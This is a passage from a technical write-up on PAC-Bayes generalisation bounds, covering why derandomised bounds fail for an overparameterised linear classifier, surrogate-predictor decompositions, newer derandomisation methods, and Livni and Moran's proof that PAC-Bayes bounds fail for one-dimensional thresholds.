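Type B avoids the correction terms by using margins. Define the margin error at γ as the share of points whose margin is below γ, which makes it stricter than the ordinary error. The conversion requires a posterior Q_h that satisfies two inequalities at every input x and label y:

[h is wrong] ≤ average over Q_h of [margin below γ/2] ≤ [margin of h is below γ].

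Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Where h is wrong, practically every model drawn from Q_h must have a margin below γ/2. Where h has a margin of at least γ, practically every such model must have a margin of at least γ/2. Noise that always shifts the output by less than γ/2 meets both requirements.

The PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy classifier, with errors counted at margin γ/2, then carries over directly:

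(true error of h) − (training margin error of h at γ) ≤ √(2c) + 2c.

Nagarajan cites a 2002 bound by Langford and Shawe-Taylor and a 2018 bound for neural networks by Neyshabur and colleagues as type B conversions.

Let ε_B be the best bound of this kind, again with the most favourable prior and posteriors. Theorem J.2 states that there is a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − 3δ for which

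ε_B ≥ max [ê_S(h) − e_γ(h)] − (e^(3/2) − 1)(ε̂ + ε_gen).

Here e_γ(h) is the true margin error of h at γ, and ε̂ and ε_gen now refer to margin errors. The maximum runs over the datasets in the collection and the classifiers learned from them. The proof has the same two cases as before, without correction terms, because the two inequalities give ê_S(h) ≤ a and b ≤ e_γ(h).

The linear classifier has room for such a margin. With the number of noise coordinates that Theorem 3.1 demands, all training margins are at least 10 with high probability, and all but a fraction ε of new points have margins of at least 2. Nagarajan and Kolter obtain the corollary

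ε_B ≥ 1 − (e^(3/2) − 1)ε ≈ 1 − 3.48ε,

which is about 0.97 for ε = 0.01. (Substituting into the theorem gives 1 − 4.48ε, or about 0.96, because e_γ(h) may itself be as large as ε. The printed figure is nevertheless true, as a direct calculation shows.)

### How many nats type B must spend

The direct calculation also follows from the proof, although the paper does not state it. Since h is wrong on every point of S′, the first type B inequality forces the noisy classifier to have a margin error of exactly 1 there. The second inequality keeps its true margin error b at or below ε. So

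kl(1‖b) = ln(1/b) ≥ ln(1/ε),

and the PAC-Bayes inequality on S′ gives

KL(Q_h‖P) ≥ (m − 1)·ln(1/ε) − ln(2m/δ).

With m = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is 4,588 nats, or about 4.6 nats per example. The expression √(2c) + 2c is then at least 12, far above the 0.97 in the corollary.

The noisy classifier has no margin errors on the real training set, so even the kl form, the sharpest version of the inequality, only bounds its true error by 1 − exp(−c). With c at least ln(1/ε), this bound is at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, the bound is at least 99% for a classifier that errs on at most 1% of new points.

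The argument requires the inequality to hold on S′, where it fails with probability at most δ, as it does on S. As in the proof of Theorem 3.1, the true margin error may also exceed ε (probability at most δ), and some point of S′ may be classified correctly (probability at most 2δ/3). With δ = 0.01, the lower limit on the KL divergence therefore holds for more than 97% of training sets. We use S′ only to find out how large the divergence is, and the bound that stays constant is the one a practitioner would compute from S.

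The required divergence grows as the classifier improves. At ε = 0.0001 it is 9.2 nats per example, twice as much as at ε = 0.01. A model with true error ε misclassifies all of m fresh points with probability ε^m. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so S′ can be treated as a fresh dataset when calculating probabilities under P. Among models with error ε, those that misclassify all of S′ therefore typically have only about ε^m of the prior probability. The posterior must consist of exactly these models, so its divergence from P is about ln(1/ε^m) = m·ln(1/ε) nats.

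The argument also holds for a data-dependent prior. Suppose we train the prior on half of the data, train the classifier on all of it and evaluate the bound on the second half. If we reverse the noise in the second half only, the resulting dataset is as likely as the original second half and is also independent of the prior. The classifier has memorised the original noise in that half, so it misclassifies every point whose noise is reversed, and the penalty is again 4.6 nats for each example in the half. Training the classifier without the second half would remove the penalty, but the result would then be a held-out bound.

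### Softer conversions

Gaussian noise occasionally produces arbitrarily large shifts, so an ordinary Gaussian posterior cannot satisfy the two inequalities at every input. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, relax this requirement for models whose output varies smoothly with their weights. Their first theorem bounds the margin error of each model, noisy and fixed, by that of the other plus a term τ that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. To bound the error of the fixed model, they apply one of these bounds to the data distribution and the other to the training set.

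The theorem holds for any distribution of labelled inputs, so we can also apply it the other way round, to a distribution that picks points at random from S′. The noisy classifier then has a margin error of at least 1 − τ on S′ and at most ε + τ on new data. For τ = ε = 0.01, the inequality gives kl(0.99‖0.02) = 3.8 nats per example, only slightly less than the 4.6 of the strict version. A large τ makes the bound loose by itself.

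Gaussian posteriors have a much larger divergence than this minimum. In the example with 1.6 million noise coordinates, take γ = 2, so that the noise may shift the output by at most 1. If the Gaussian has the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, σ must be at most 0.076 to keep the chance of a larger shift in a given direction to 1%. Even with the Gaussian prior that minimises the average divergence, that average is about 1,200 nats per example.

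### What the theorems leave open

Nagarajan and Kolter analyse two conversions and do not claim that these are the only ones. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) mentions a third approach, a bound by Miyaguchi that uses chaining. The paper also questions what derandomised PAC-Bayes bounds add, since Rademacher complexity can give finer bounds for a fixed model. Rademacher bounds also fail on the linear classifier, because Theorem 3.1 covers them.

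The more important gap concerns strictly one-sided conversions. Nagarajan and Kolter only suspect that none exist, because the kl inequality is itself two-sided. A small right-hand side therefore forces the noisy classifier's training error and true error to be close. This is correct, but it concerns only the noisy classifier. Both theorems also need the conversion to tie the noisy classifier to h on S′. Type B does this by imposing its conditions at every input, and type A by penalising any difference between the two on every dataset in 𝒮. To bound the true error of h, it would be enough for the noisy classifier to have at least as high an error as h on new data and a low error on the actual training set. The proof does not exclude a conversion that requires only these two conditions.

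*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) attributes the failure to a related feature, a penalty whose size depends on the learned model but not on the training set that produced it. The paper suggests that a bound could avoid this by assuming from the start that the learner always fits its data perfectly, since setting the training error to zero in an ordinary bound is not enough. A bound built on that assumption needs to hold only for models with zero training error, and it can use a one-sided probability estimate.

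For type B, a one-sided estimate would not help by itself, because the posterior would still have to fail on S′ and its KL divergence would be just as large. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* proposes a PAC-Bayes bound, based on the marginal likelihood, that also differs in using one Bayesian posterior for each training set instead of a separate posterior for each trained model. The bound holds with high probability for a model drawn from that posterior. The theorems therefore do not cover it, but it applies to a network trained by gradient descent only if training behaves like a draw from the posterior.

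Weight decay would not tighten these bounds in this example. If we add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the learner's objective and minimise it fully, the weights become Σ y·x divided by λ. They point in the same direction as before, so the classifier makes the same predictions and still misclassifies all of S′. Another form of explicit regularisation might tighten the bounds, as it might for uniform convergence, but it would have to shrink the noise weights more than the signal weights.

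## What the proof leaves open: bounds through a surrogate predictor

Nagarajan and Kolter derive their limit on type A bounds by pairing the trained classifier h with the noise-negated dataset S′. In practice, one evaluates a bound on h and the training set S that produced it, where the type A bound can be small even though the classifier and data distribution are the same.

### Type A on the classifier's own training set

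The definition of ε_A covers every pair of classifier and dataset, but the PAC-Bayes inequality doesn't require all of these pairs. With probability 1 − δ, it holds for all posteriors at once on the sample drawn, so we can evaluate the expression for h and S alone.

Let the prior and the posterior both be a point mass on the weights (2mu, 0), so the KL divergence is zero. The prior depends on u, which the definition allows. The surrogate predictor with these weights is the trained classifier without its memorised noise. The surrogate never makes a mistake and h makes none on S, so the change in training error is zero. The change in true error equals the true error of h, which is 3 in 10 million if there are 1,600 noise coordinates per training example. The rest of the bound is √(2c) + 2c, where c = ln(2m/δ)/(m − 1). The table uses δ = 0.01 and lets the number of noise coordinates grow with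 m.

| Sample size m | Type A expression for h and S | Type A expression for h and S′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 1.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 1.02 |

Nagarajan and Kolter do not carry out this calculation, but it uses only their definitions. On the training set, the bound falls roughly as 1/√m. On S′, the surrogate classifies every point correctly and h misclassifies every point, so the change in training error is 1. This term keeps the bound above 1 and accounts for the whole difference between the two cases.

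The term is 1 only because type A takes an absolute value. To bound how far the true error of h exceeds its training error, we add ê(Q) − ê(h), the surrogate's training error minus that of h. On S′ this difference is −1, which lowers the bound. If we keep the signs, the expression at m = 1,000 is at most 0.18 plus the true error of h for every pair of classifier and dataset, including the worst case.

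### The term that nobody can observe

This small bound does not by itself guarantee that h has a low error. The surrogate has a true error of zero, so the change in true error, Δ(h, Q, D), equals e(h). At m = 1,000 the bound is therefore e(h) ≤ 0.18 + e(h), which is true of any classifier. To get a guarantee, we would have to show separately that Δ(h, Q, D) is small, which amounts to showing that h generalises.

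Nagarajan and Kolter already considered this surrogate, the classifier with w₂ set to zero. They remark that it has a non-vacuous bound because it has very few parameters, but that this would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. They add that their result rules out extending such a bound to the original classifier in this example. This is correct for two-sided uniform convergence but too strong as a claim about all proofs, because the margin calculation for fresh points shows that h rarely errs. However, that calculation uses neither a PAC-Bayes inequality nor the surrogate.

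Extra data could also be used to bound Δ(h, Q, D), which is at most the probability that h and the surrogate disagree on a new input. Measuring disagreement takes no labels. If the two agree on all of 1,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, then with 99% confidence they disagree on at most 0.46% of all inputs. The training inputs cannot replace fresh ones, because h has memorised them. The result is therefore a held-out bound, and its only advantage over the usual kind is that the held-out inputs need no labels.

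Type B has no such escape, because its posterior must err wherever h errs, and the surrogate is right on all of S′.

Changing the margin parameter γ does not help either. Let b be the noisy classifier's true margin error at γ/2. Its margin error on S′ is 1, so the PAC-Bayes inequality gives c ≥ ln(1/b). The bound computed from S is therefore at least 1 − exp(−c), which is at least 1 − b. A valid bound is also at least b. Since either b or 1 − b is at least 1/2, no choice of γ, prior or posterior gives an error guarantee below 50%.

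### Splitting the gap into three parts

Negrea and colleagues turned the idea of a surrogate into a general method, as a direct response to Nagarajan and Kolter. Their starting point is an identity that holds for any surrogate Q, randomised or not:

E[e(h) − ê(h)] = E[e(h) − e(Q)] + E[e(Q) − ê(Q)] + E[ê(Q) − ê(h)].

The averages run over training sets. The right-hand side contains the change in true error, the surrogate's generalisation gap and the change in training error. These are the same terms as in type A, with their signs kept. The surrogate may depend on the training data in any way and need not be a cloud around h. A good surrogate fits the training data somewhat worse than h, but its generalisation gap is easier to bound.

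Uniform convergence only has to bound the surrogate's gap. For an error rate, this gap is at most the probability that Q falls outside some fixed class, plus the average of the largest gap within the class. The other two differences must be bounded separately, so the method separates the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the rest.

To say precisely what fails in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the paper also needed a new definition. A Glivenko–Cantelli class is a class of functions whose largest difference between sample average and true average tends to zero as the sample grows. The class and the distribution stay fixed in this definition, whereas the linear example has a new distribution and more coordinates for each m. Negrea and colleagues therefore consider a sequence of learning problems, each with its own distribution, class ℋ and sample size. The sequence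 is structural Glivenko–Cantelli if

E[ largest value of |e(h) − ê(h)| over h in ℋ ] → 0

along the sequence. If the problem stays the same and only the sample grows, this is the classical property. The linear classifiers lack the structural property, and the aim is to find surrogates that have it.

### Removing the noise from the labels

Their first application is linear regression with more features than examples. The labels are a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ², and the learner picks the smallest weight vector that fits all the noisy labels exactly. In 2019 Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found conditions, which they called benign, where the learner's squared error on new data still tends to σ², the lowest possible value. Roughly, the features must have few high-variance directions compared with m, and far more than m low-variance directions over which the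 fitted noise can spread.

The generalisation gap therefore tends to σ² rather than zero. Uniform convergence gives a larger value. Negrea and colleagues prove that for any collection of training sets with probability above 2/3, the average largest gap exceeds 1.5σ² for arbitrarily large samples.

Their surrogate is the smallest weight vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under the benign conditions, and with limited signal strength, the parts behave as follows:

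- The change in true error tends to zero, by Bartlett and colleagues' analysis.
- The surrogate's gap tends to zero uniformly over all the surrogates that could arise, so these have the structural property.
- The change in training error is the average squared label noise, which tends to σ².

The sum is σ², as it should be. This surrogate depends on the true weights, so nobody could compute it from data. It can help prove a theorem about a class of problems but cannot certify a particular trained model.

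The paper originally claimed the structural property, and a new error bound, under conditions slightly weaker than the benign ones. Alexander Tsigler then pointed out that a technical lemma lacked a hypothesis. The corrected version assumes the benign conditions, and its error bound essentially matches the one that Bartlett and colleagues had already proved. The surrogate thus gives a new interpretation of a known result but does not extend it. The error did not affect the paper's other example.

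### Forgetting part of the training data

Many problems have no label noise to remove, so Negrea and colleagues propose a more general recipe. It discards some information about the training set and defines Q as the distribution of classifiers that the learner might have produced given what is left. This is like redrawing the discarded part at random and retraining. By the definition of conditional probability, the average true error of Q equals that of h, so the change in true error, which was the unobservable term in type A, is zero on average. However, Q has a higher training error than h.

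They test the recipe on an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Each input is a uniformly random string of 2d bits, and its label is 1 if at most d of the bits are 1. The antipode of an input is the string with every bit flipped. It has the opposite label unless exactly d bits are 1, in which case both strings get label 1, but a tie-breaking rule would fix this. The learner outputs a rule that is correct except that it mislabels the antipode of each training input unless that antipode is also in the training set.

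This learner makes no training errors, and its true error is at most m/2^(2d). Here S′ consists of the antipodes of the training points. It is as likely a dataset as the original, and the learner almost always gets every point in it wrong. The average largest gap is therefore at least 1 − m(m + 1)/2^(2d+1), which is practically 1.

The surrogate forgets the first k bits of every training input. To mislabel a particular antipode it would have to guess those k bits correctly, so its average error on the antipodes falls to about 2^(−k). Its true error stays as low as before. For the original learner, Negrea and colleagues obtain the bound

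E[e(h) − ê(h)] ≤ (m − 1)/2^(2d) + 2√(ln 2) · √m · √((2d − k)m + 1) / 2^k.

The table evaluates it for 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each.

| Bits forgotten, k | Surrogate's error on the antipodes | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 15.4 |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.014 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 0.00001 |

Discarding a fifth of each input is enough to give a gap bound of 1.4%. At 10 bits the surrogate already does well on the antipodes, but the bound is still vacuous, which the paper suggests may be due to how it bounds the Rademacher complexity. The example proves that uniform convergence can fail for a learner but hold for a closely related one. The paper acknowledges that the example was not needed to show that the original learner generalises, because the true error can be read off from the construction.

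We can apply the same method to the linear classifier, which the paper doesn't do. Suppose we redraw a share f of the noise coordinates in every training example. The surrogate then retains only a share 1 − f of the memorised noise, so the typical margin on S′ rises from −28 to 4 − 32(1 − f). This becomes positive only when f exceeds 7/8. At f = 15/16 the margin is 2, and the surrogate gets about 0.6% of the noise-negated points wrong. To classify S′ well, the surrogate must lose most of what the linear classifier memorised, whereas a small loss is enough for the bit-string learner.

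If we redraw all of the noise, Q becomes the distribution of classifiers over all possible training sets. It no longer depends on S, so we can use it as the prior too, and the KL divergence is zero. At m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the kl form of the bound gives about 1.2% for the average error of the classifiers that this learner produces. However, every classifier drawn from Q has trained on other noise, so S serves only as a test set. Negrea and colleagues warn that the decomposition becomes a tautology in this limit. It is also a tautology if we redraw none of the noise, because Q then equals h. A useful surrogate must lie between these extremes, and to construct one by conditioning, we must know the data distribution well enough to redraw part of the data.

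### Conversions that hold at every input

Several conversions have appeared since the 2019 proof. The linear classifier is a convenient test for them, because the important part of each is how it links the fixed classifier h to the posterior Q.

The margin bounds of Banerjee and colleagues tie the noisy classifier to h on S′ almost as strictly as type B does. The key assumption is that the gradient and curvature of the output with respect to the weights stay within fixed limits for all weights and inputs. If each of the two links between the classifiers adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the true error is still at least about 49%, whatever the margin.

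The extension to ReLU networks has a separate problem. It counts a training point as correct only if its margin exceeds 2G‖w‖ plus further positive terms, where G is the limit on the length of the gradient. The paper treats networks whose output scales as the k-th power of the weights, where k is the depth. For these networks, the output equals w·∇/k by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, where ∇ is the gradient, so it is never larger than G‖w‖/k. No training point can therefore reach the required margin, and the bound exceeds 1. The paper proposes to absorb the extra margin by rescaling the weights, but larger weights also produce a larger gradient, so G has to increase too.

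A more flexible link comes from Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*. Let q₁ be the average error of the posterior on the inputs that h gets wrong, and q₀ its average error on the inputs that h gets right. Then e(Q) = q₁·e(h) + q₀·(1 − e(h)), and solving for e(h) gives

e(h) = (e(Q) − q₀)/(q₁ − q₀).

This is exact and holds for any h and Q, provided that q₁ and q₀ differ. That condition excludes the noise-free surrogate (2mu, 0), which never errs, so q₁ = q₀ = 0. To bound e(h), we need a posterior that errs more often where h errs, and we need to know how much more often.

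Leblanc and Germain give two ways to assess q₁. The first estimates it from the training points that h gets wrong. This requires h to be fixed before the data arrive, and it can't be used if h makes no training errors. The second uses the classifier's structure to prove a lower bound on q₁ that holds for all models at once. For a weighted vote between two classes with Gaussian noise around the weights, the noisy vote is wrong at least half the time wherever h is wrong, so q₁ ≥ 1/2 and e(h) ≤ 2e(Q).

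The same factor of 2 holds at every input, including those in S′, for the linear classifier with a Gaussian posterior centred on its weights. Let b = e(Q). Since the noisy classifier errs on at least half of S′, the PAC-Bayes inequality gives c ≥ kl(1/2‖b). The bound on e(Q) computed from S is then at least 1 − 2√(b(1 − b)), and it must also be at least b to be valid. The larger of these two values is smallest at b = 1/5, where both equal 1/5, so the bound on e(Q) is at least 1/5. Doubling it gives a bound of at least 40% on the error of h, which is slightly better than type B's 50% but doesn't shrink with more data.

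The framework has done better on real data, though only for majority votes. Leblanc and Germain compared it with five other bounds on 12 datasets, and its bound was always at least as good as the best of them. However, the better bound sometimes came with a less accurate classifier. For a vote of 200 decision trees on handwritten digits, their method gave an error bound of 23.6% for a classifier with a test error of 22.6%, while the standard factor-2 method gave a higher bound of 26.9% for a classifier with a test error of only 8.0%. They leave neural networks to future work.

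### Covering one random draw

Disintegrated bounds avoid the conversion. Versions by Rivasplata and colleagues and by Viallard and colleagues hold with high probability for a single model drawn from the posterior (*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, 2026). They assume that this draw is random, but gradient descent on a given training set always returns the same linear classifier. The posterior would therefore have to be a point mass, which has an infinite divergence from any continuous prior.

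If one added Gaussian noise of width σ to the trained weights once and kept the result, the bound would cover the model in use. The bound's penalty depends on the log ratio of that model's density under the posterior to its density under the prior. On average, this log ratio equals the KL divergence of the Gaussian posteriors considered earlier, which is too large at every σ that leaves the classifier accurate.

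### The exact cost for smooth losses

The most recent of these conversions keeps the signs that type A discards. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from the Jensen gap, which is the loss at the average weights minus the average loss over the posterior. Let L_D and L_S be the loss on new data and on the training set, and let h have the average weights of Q. The exact cost of replacing Q by h is

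Ω = [L_D(h) − L_D(Q)] − [L_S(h) − L_S(Q)],

or the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the training set. On S′ the memorised noise makes L_S(h) large, which lowers Ω. As an identity, this conversion passes the test that type A fails.

Part of Ω is again unobservable because it involves the loss on new data. When the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss of h is never larger than the average loss of Q, so the first bracket is at most zero and the rest can be computed. But the inequality holds at every input, so the posterior's average loss on S′ is also at least as large as that of h, and the KL divergence has to offset any extra loss.

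Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound Ω for all weight vectors of length at most R at once, without assuming convexity. They use Rademacher complexity and assume that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β. They point out that all the added terms in their bound vanish as the sample grows, unlike the error term in Banerjee and colleagues' bound. The added terms vanish if the length of the weights stays fixed, but in the linear example the length is about 6√m, so R has to grow with the sample.

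For a linear classifier with one output and a loss between 0 and 1, the two main terms of their bound are 2βRσM²/√m and √(KL(Q‖P)/(2m)), where M is the largest input length and σ is the width of the noise. With M² about 32, R = 6√m and a prior centred at zero, m cancels, leaving 384βσ and 3/σ. A smooth loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 36 has a β of at least 4/36², or about 0.003. With that smallest β and the best σ, the two terms sum to about 3.8 for every sample size.

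Better constants could lower this figure but not make the bound informative. Both steps of the derivation limit deviations in either direction, so the total penalty must also cover the difference between the loss of h on S′, which is 1, and its loss ℓ on new data. The penalty, and therefore the bound, is at least 1 − ℓ. A valid bound on the loss is also at least ℓ. Since ℓ and 1 − ℓ cannot both be below 50%, the bound again cannot guarantee a loss below 50%.

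## Proof that randomised classifiers fail on one-dimensional thresholds

For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, some randomised classifier always had a tight bound, but that bound was hard to extend to the trained model. A PAC-Bayes bound can also fail for the randomised classifier itself, even on one of the easiest problems in learning theory, finding a cut-off on a line. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran (2020) proved that for any algorithm that learns this task, there is a data distribution on which its PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large.

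### Finding a cut-off

The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to n. An input x has the label −1 if x ≤ k and +1 if x > k, where k is an unknown cut-off. The labels have no noise. A consistent learner returns a cut-off that fits all the training examples.

The learner's error is at most ε if the training sample contains an input from each of two groups: the inputs just below the true cut-off that together have probability ε, and those just above it that also have probability ε. The chance that a sample of m examples misses at least one group is at most 2(1 − ε)^m, so about ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough for confidence 1 − δ, whatever n is. For an error of at most 25% with 99% confidence, 19 examples are enough.

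Suppose that the inputs are uniform, the true cut-off is in the middle, and the learner puts its cut-off at the largest training input labelled −1, so the posterior is a point mass. The best prior is again the average posterior over all training sets, and with this prior the average KL divergence is about 1 + ln(n/m) nats. The table shows the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound at this average, with δ = 0.05.

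| Number of possible inputs n | Bound with 50 examples | Bound with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 31% | 1.8% |
| 2^64 | 63% | 4.8% |
| 10^100 | 99% | 21% |
| True error for any of these n | 2% | 0.1% |

The bound rises with n although the true error stays the same. For any sample size, a large enough n makes the bound vacuous. A learner that randomised its cut-off, for example, could do better on this distribution, so the table alone proves little about PAC-Bayes in general.

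### The theorem

Livni and Moran's Theorem 2 covers every learner, including those that add noise to their output or return rules that are not cut-offs. It uses the function

Φ(m, γ, n) = log⁽ᵐ⁾(n) / (10m/γ)^(3m),

where log⁽ᵐ⁾ means taking the logarithm m times in a row. For fixed m and γ, Φ grows without limit as n grows, though extremely slowly.

Take any m and n above 1, any γ between 0 and 1, and any algorithm that learns from m examples. Then there is a noiseless distribution on {1, …, n} such that, for every prior P, at least one of the following holds with probability at least 1/16 over the training sample:

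KL(Q‖P) is at least of order (γ²/m²) · log(Φ/m), up to smaller logarithmic factors,

e(Q) > 1/2 − γ − m/Φ.

Fix the sample size m and any number N, however large. By the corollary, for every algorithm there is a noiseless distribution on the whole numbers such that, for any prior P, with probability at least 1/16, either KL(Q‖P) > N or e(Q) > 1/4. The prior is chosen last, so it may be tailored to both the distribution and the algorithm.

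If an algorithm keeps its error below 1/4 on 99% of samples, its KL divergence must exceed N on at least 5% of them. The PAC-Bayes inequality still holds on those samples but guarantees nothing. The theorem allows a small bound on the other 95%, so it rules out only a PAC-Bayes proof that the algorithm succeeds with 99% confidence.

### The proof for one learner

Livni and Moran explain the proof using a simple randomised learner. It puts its cut-off at one of the m training inputs, chosen with probability proportional to exp(−ê), where ê is the training error of that cut-off. Because exp(−ê) varies so little with ê, the learner would err about 23% of the time even with unlimited data, if inputs are uniform and the true cut-off is in the middle. But the argument works for any decreasing function of ê, including steeper ones that make the learner accurate.

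The proof starts with a property called homogeneity. At a new point x, the learner predicts +1 with probability equal to the total weight of the training inputs below x. This probability depends on the order and labels of the training inputs and on how many of them lie below x, but not on the distances between points. Training on the inputs 1, 5 and 8 gives the same probability at 6 as training on 10, 70 and 100 gives at 80, if the labels match.

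Let pᵢ be the probability of predicting +1 at a point with i training inputs below it. Since p₀ = 0 and pₘ = 1, the probability must rise by at least 1/m at one of the m training inputs. For this learner, it does so at the cut-off with the fewest training errors, which has the largest weight. Livni and Moran call an index i sensitive if such a jump occurs there.

Let the inputs be uniform on {1, …, n}, with the true cut-off at n/2. Suppose we move only the training input at the jump, keeping it within the interval I between its neighbours and on the same side of n/2. Its order and label stay the same, so by homogeneity the jump moves with it and keeps its size. The posterior therefore reveals which of the |I| equally likely positions this input occupies, and the prior cannot contain that information because it is chosen before the training data are seen.

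The sensitivity lemma converts this information into nats. If we draw r models from the posterior, we can calculate the share that predict +1 at any point in I. This share is lower to the left of the jump than to the right, so a binary search can find the jump by checking about log₂|I| points. For a jump of size g, r of order (ln ln|I|)/g² is enough for the search to succeed with probability at least 1/2.

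Suppose we draw the r models from the prior instead. The search ends in only one place, so its success probabilities for different positions (taking every second one, to avoid overlaps) add up to at most 1. For at least a quarter of all positions, the prior therefore succeeds with probability at most 4/|I|. Raising this probability to 1/2 requires a divergence of at least ½ ln(|I|/16) between the two sets of r draws. The draws are independent and contribute equally, so

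KL(Q‖P) ≥ ln(|I|/16) / (2r).

With high enough probability, the interval contains at least on the order of n/m² points. For a fixed sample size, the divergence therefore grows like ln n, apart from a factor of ln ln n. For a learner that returns a single cut-off, the jump is 1 and one draw is enough to locate it, which is why the divergence in the table was as large as 1 + ln(n/m).

### Why the distribution must come after the algorithm

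This proof cannot choose one hard distribution and show that every algorithm fails on it, as many impossibility proofs do. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can place about 1/ε cut-offs, called a finite cover, so that every possible cut-off agrees with one of them on all but ε/2 of the probability. If the prior is uniform over the cover and the learner returns the member with the fewest training errors, the KL divergence is only about ln(1/ε), whatever n is.

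With ε = 2%, the cover has about 50 cut-offs and the divergence is 3.9 nats. Even if the best cut-off in the cover mislabels 1% of 1,000 training examples, the kl form gives an error bound of 3.7%. So for every input distribution, some algorithm has a small bound, which means the hard distribution has to depend on the algorithm.

One learner draws its cut-off uniformly from the gap between the largest input labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1. On m uniform inputs, its average divergence from a uniform prior is about ln m − 0.4. For 1,000 examples this is 6.5 nats, which gives an error bound of 1.7% for any large n. The sensitivity argument doesn't apply because the learner's predictions inside the gap depend on distances, so the learner is not homogeneous.

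This learner fails when the inputs are spread far apart. Suppose they are the first N powers of 1,000, all equally likely. At least 99.9% of the whole numbers in any gap then lie between its upper end and the power of 1,000 just before it. The learner almost always puts its cut-off there, so it behaves like a learner that returns a single cut-off among N points, and its divergence is about 1 + ln(N/m). Drawing the cut-off uniformly on a logarithmic scale would fix this, but that learner would fail on inputs spaced even further apart.

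Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory to show that every algorithm has a hard distribution if the domain is large enough. Ramsey's theorem says that if we colour all the subsets of a given size in a large enough set, the set has a large part in which all subsets of that size are the same colour. Here the subsets have m + 1 points, and the colour records the algorithm's predictions, rounded to a fine grid, when it trains on m of the points and predicts the remaining one. The algorithm is approximately homogeneous on a part with only one colour. By the theorem, there is such a part with at least Φ points, and the hard distribution is uniform over it.

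The approach comes from Alon and colleagues, who proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) that differentially private algorithms need more and more examples to learn cut-offs as n grows. The output of such an algorithm can change only slightly when one training example changes. A single bad sample is enough to violate privacy, but a PAC-Bayes bound only has to work on typical samples. Livni and Moran therefore needed the sensitivity lemma to show that the divergence is large on a constant share of samples.

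### How large n must be

Ramsey's theorem makes the result general, but only for enormous n. With 50 examples and γ = 1/4, the denominator of Φ is about 10^495. For Φ to reach 1, n must be at least a tower of fifty 2s, each the exponent of the one below, with 10^495 at the top. The theorem is therefore uninformative for any n that a computer could store. The direct calculation in the table is much stronger, but it applies to only one learner.

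The theorem implies that a meaningful PAC-Bayes bound requires a number of examples that grows at least like log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. For n = 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits, log* n is 5. Livni and Moran regard this mild dependence as perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They leave open whether some algorithm could have a vanishing PAC-Bayes bound with only about log* n examples. Private algorithms for the same task come close to this figure, needing about (log* n)² examples.

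As with the linear classifier, the failure concerns how many examples are enough for all distributions at once, and the proof needs a new distribution for each sample size. Suppose we instead fix one distribution, with true cut-off k, and collect more data. The learner that picks the largest input labelled −1 can only return a cut-off between 0 and k, so a uniform prior over these values limits the divergence to ln(k + 1) nats. The bound then shrinks roughly as 1/m.

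The model here has a single parameter, so it is not overparameterised. Two-sided uniform convergence works well for thresholds, with a bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks like 1/√m for any n, but it fails for the linear classifier. The failure of PAC-Bayes on thresholds is therefore separate from the failure of uniform convergence on the linear classifier.

Livni and Moran conclude that an algorithm that learns cut-offs cannot be biased, in the PAC-Bayes sense, towards any prior, but this holds only for the distribution chosen against the algorithm. On uniform inputs, the learner that draws its cut-off from the gap has a posterior that stays within a few nats of a uniform prior.

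### Which other problems fail in the same way

Later work used the Littlestone dimension to identify all the classes of models that share this limitation. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best possible predictor to make when examples arrive one at a time and the predictor learns each label after guessing. It is about log₂ n for cut-offs on {1, …, n}, because the adversary can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declare every guess wrong. It is infinite for cut-offs on all the whole numbers.

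*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects results that imply a class has a learner with small KL divergence exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. "Small" here means that the divergence grows more slowly than the sample size m on almost all samples, for a prior that may depend on the data distribution. Every class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily large threshold problems, so Livni and Moran's argument applies to every such class, including linear classifiers in any number of dimensions.

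A finite Littlestone dimension does not guarantee a useful bound. Pradeep, Nachum and Gastpar (2022), in *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity*, proved that a class of Littlestone dimension d has a learner whose average KL divergence from the best prior is at most about 2^d bits. For cut-offs on {1, …, n}, this bound is about n bits, whereas the divergence is at most log₂ n bits for any learner that returns a single cut-off. They also showed that much smaller values are possible for some classes, and left the best general value open.

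### The reviewers' objection

One NeurIPS reviewer of Livni and Moran's *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that the paper stated only McAllester's square-root bound. Seeger's and Catoni's bounds are tighter and shrink like 1/m when the training error is zero, so they might avoid the problem. The meta-reviewer agreed that the chosen bound was "by far not the tightest" and recorded Livni and Moran's answer that even Seeger's bound can fail.

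The answer is correct because the theorem puts a lower limit on the KL divergence, which appears in all of these bounds. The theorem also uses noiseless distributions, the case where the tighter bounds have their advantage. Seeger's bound is essentially the kl form in the table above. The same reviewer asked whether bounds for majority votes might do better, but the standard factor-2 bound for a vote includes the same divergence.

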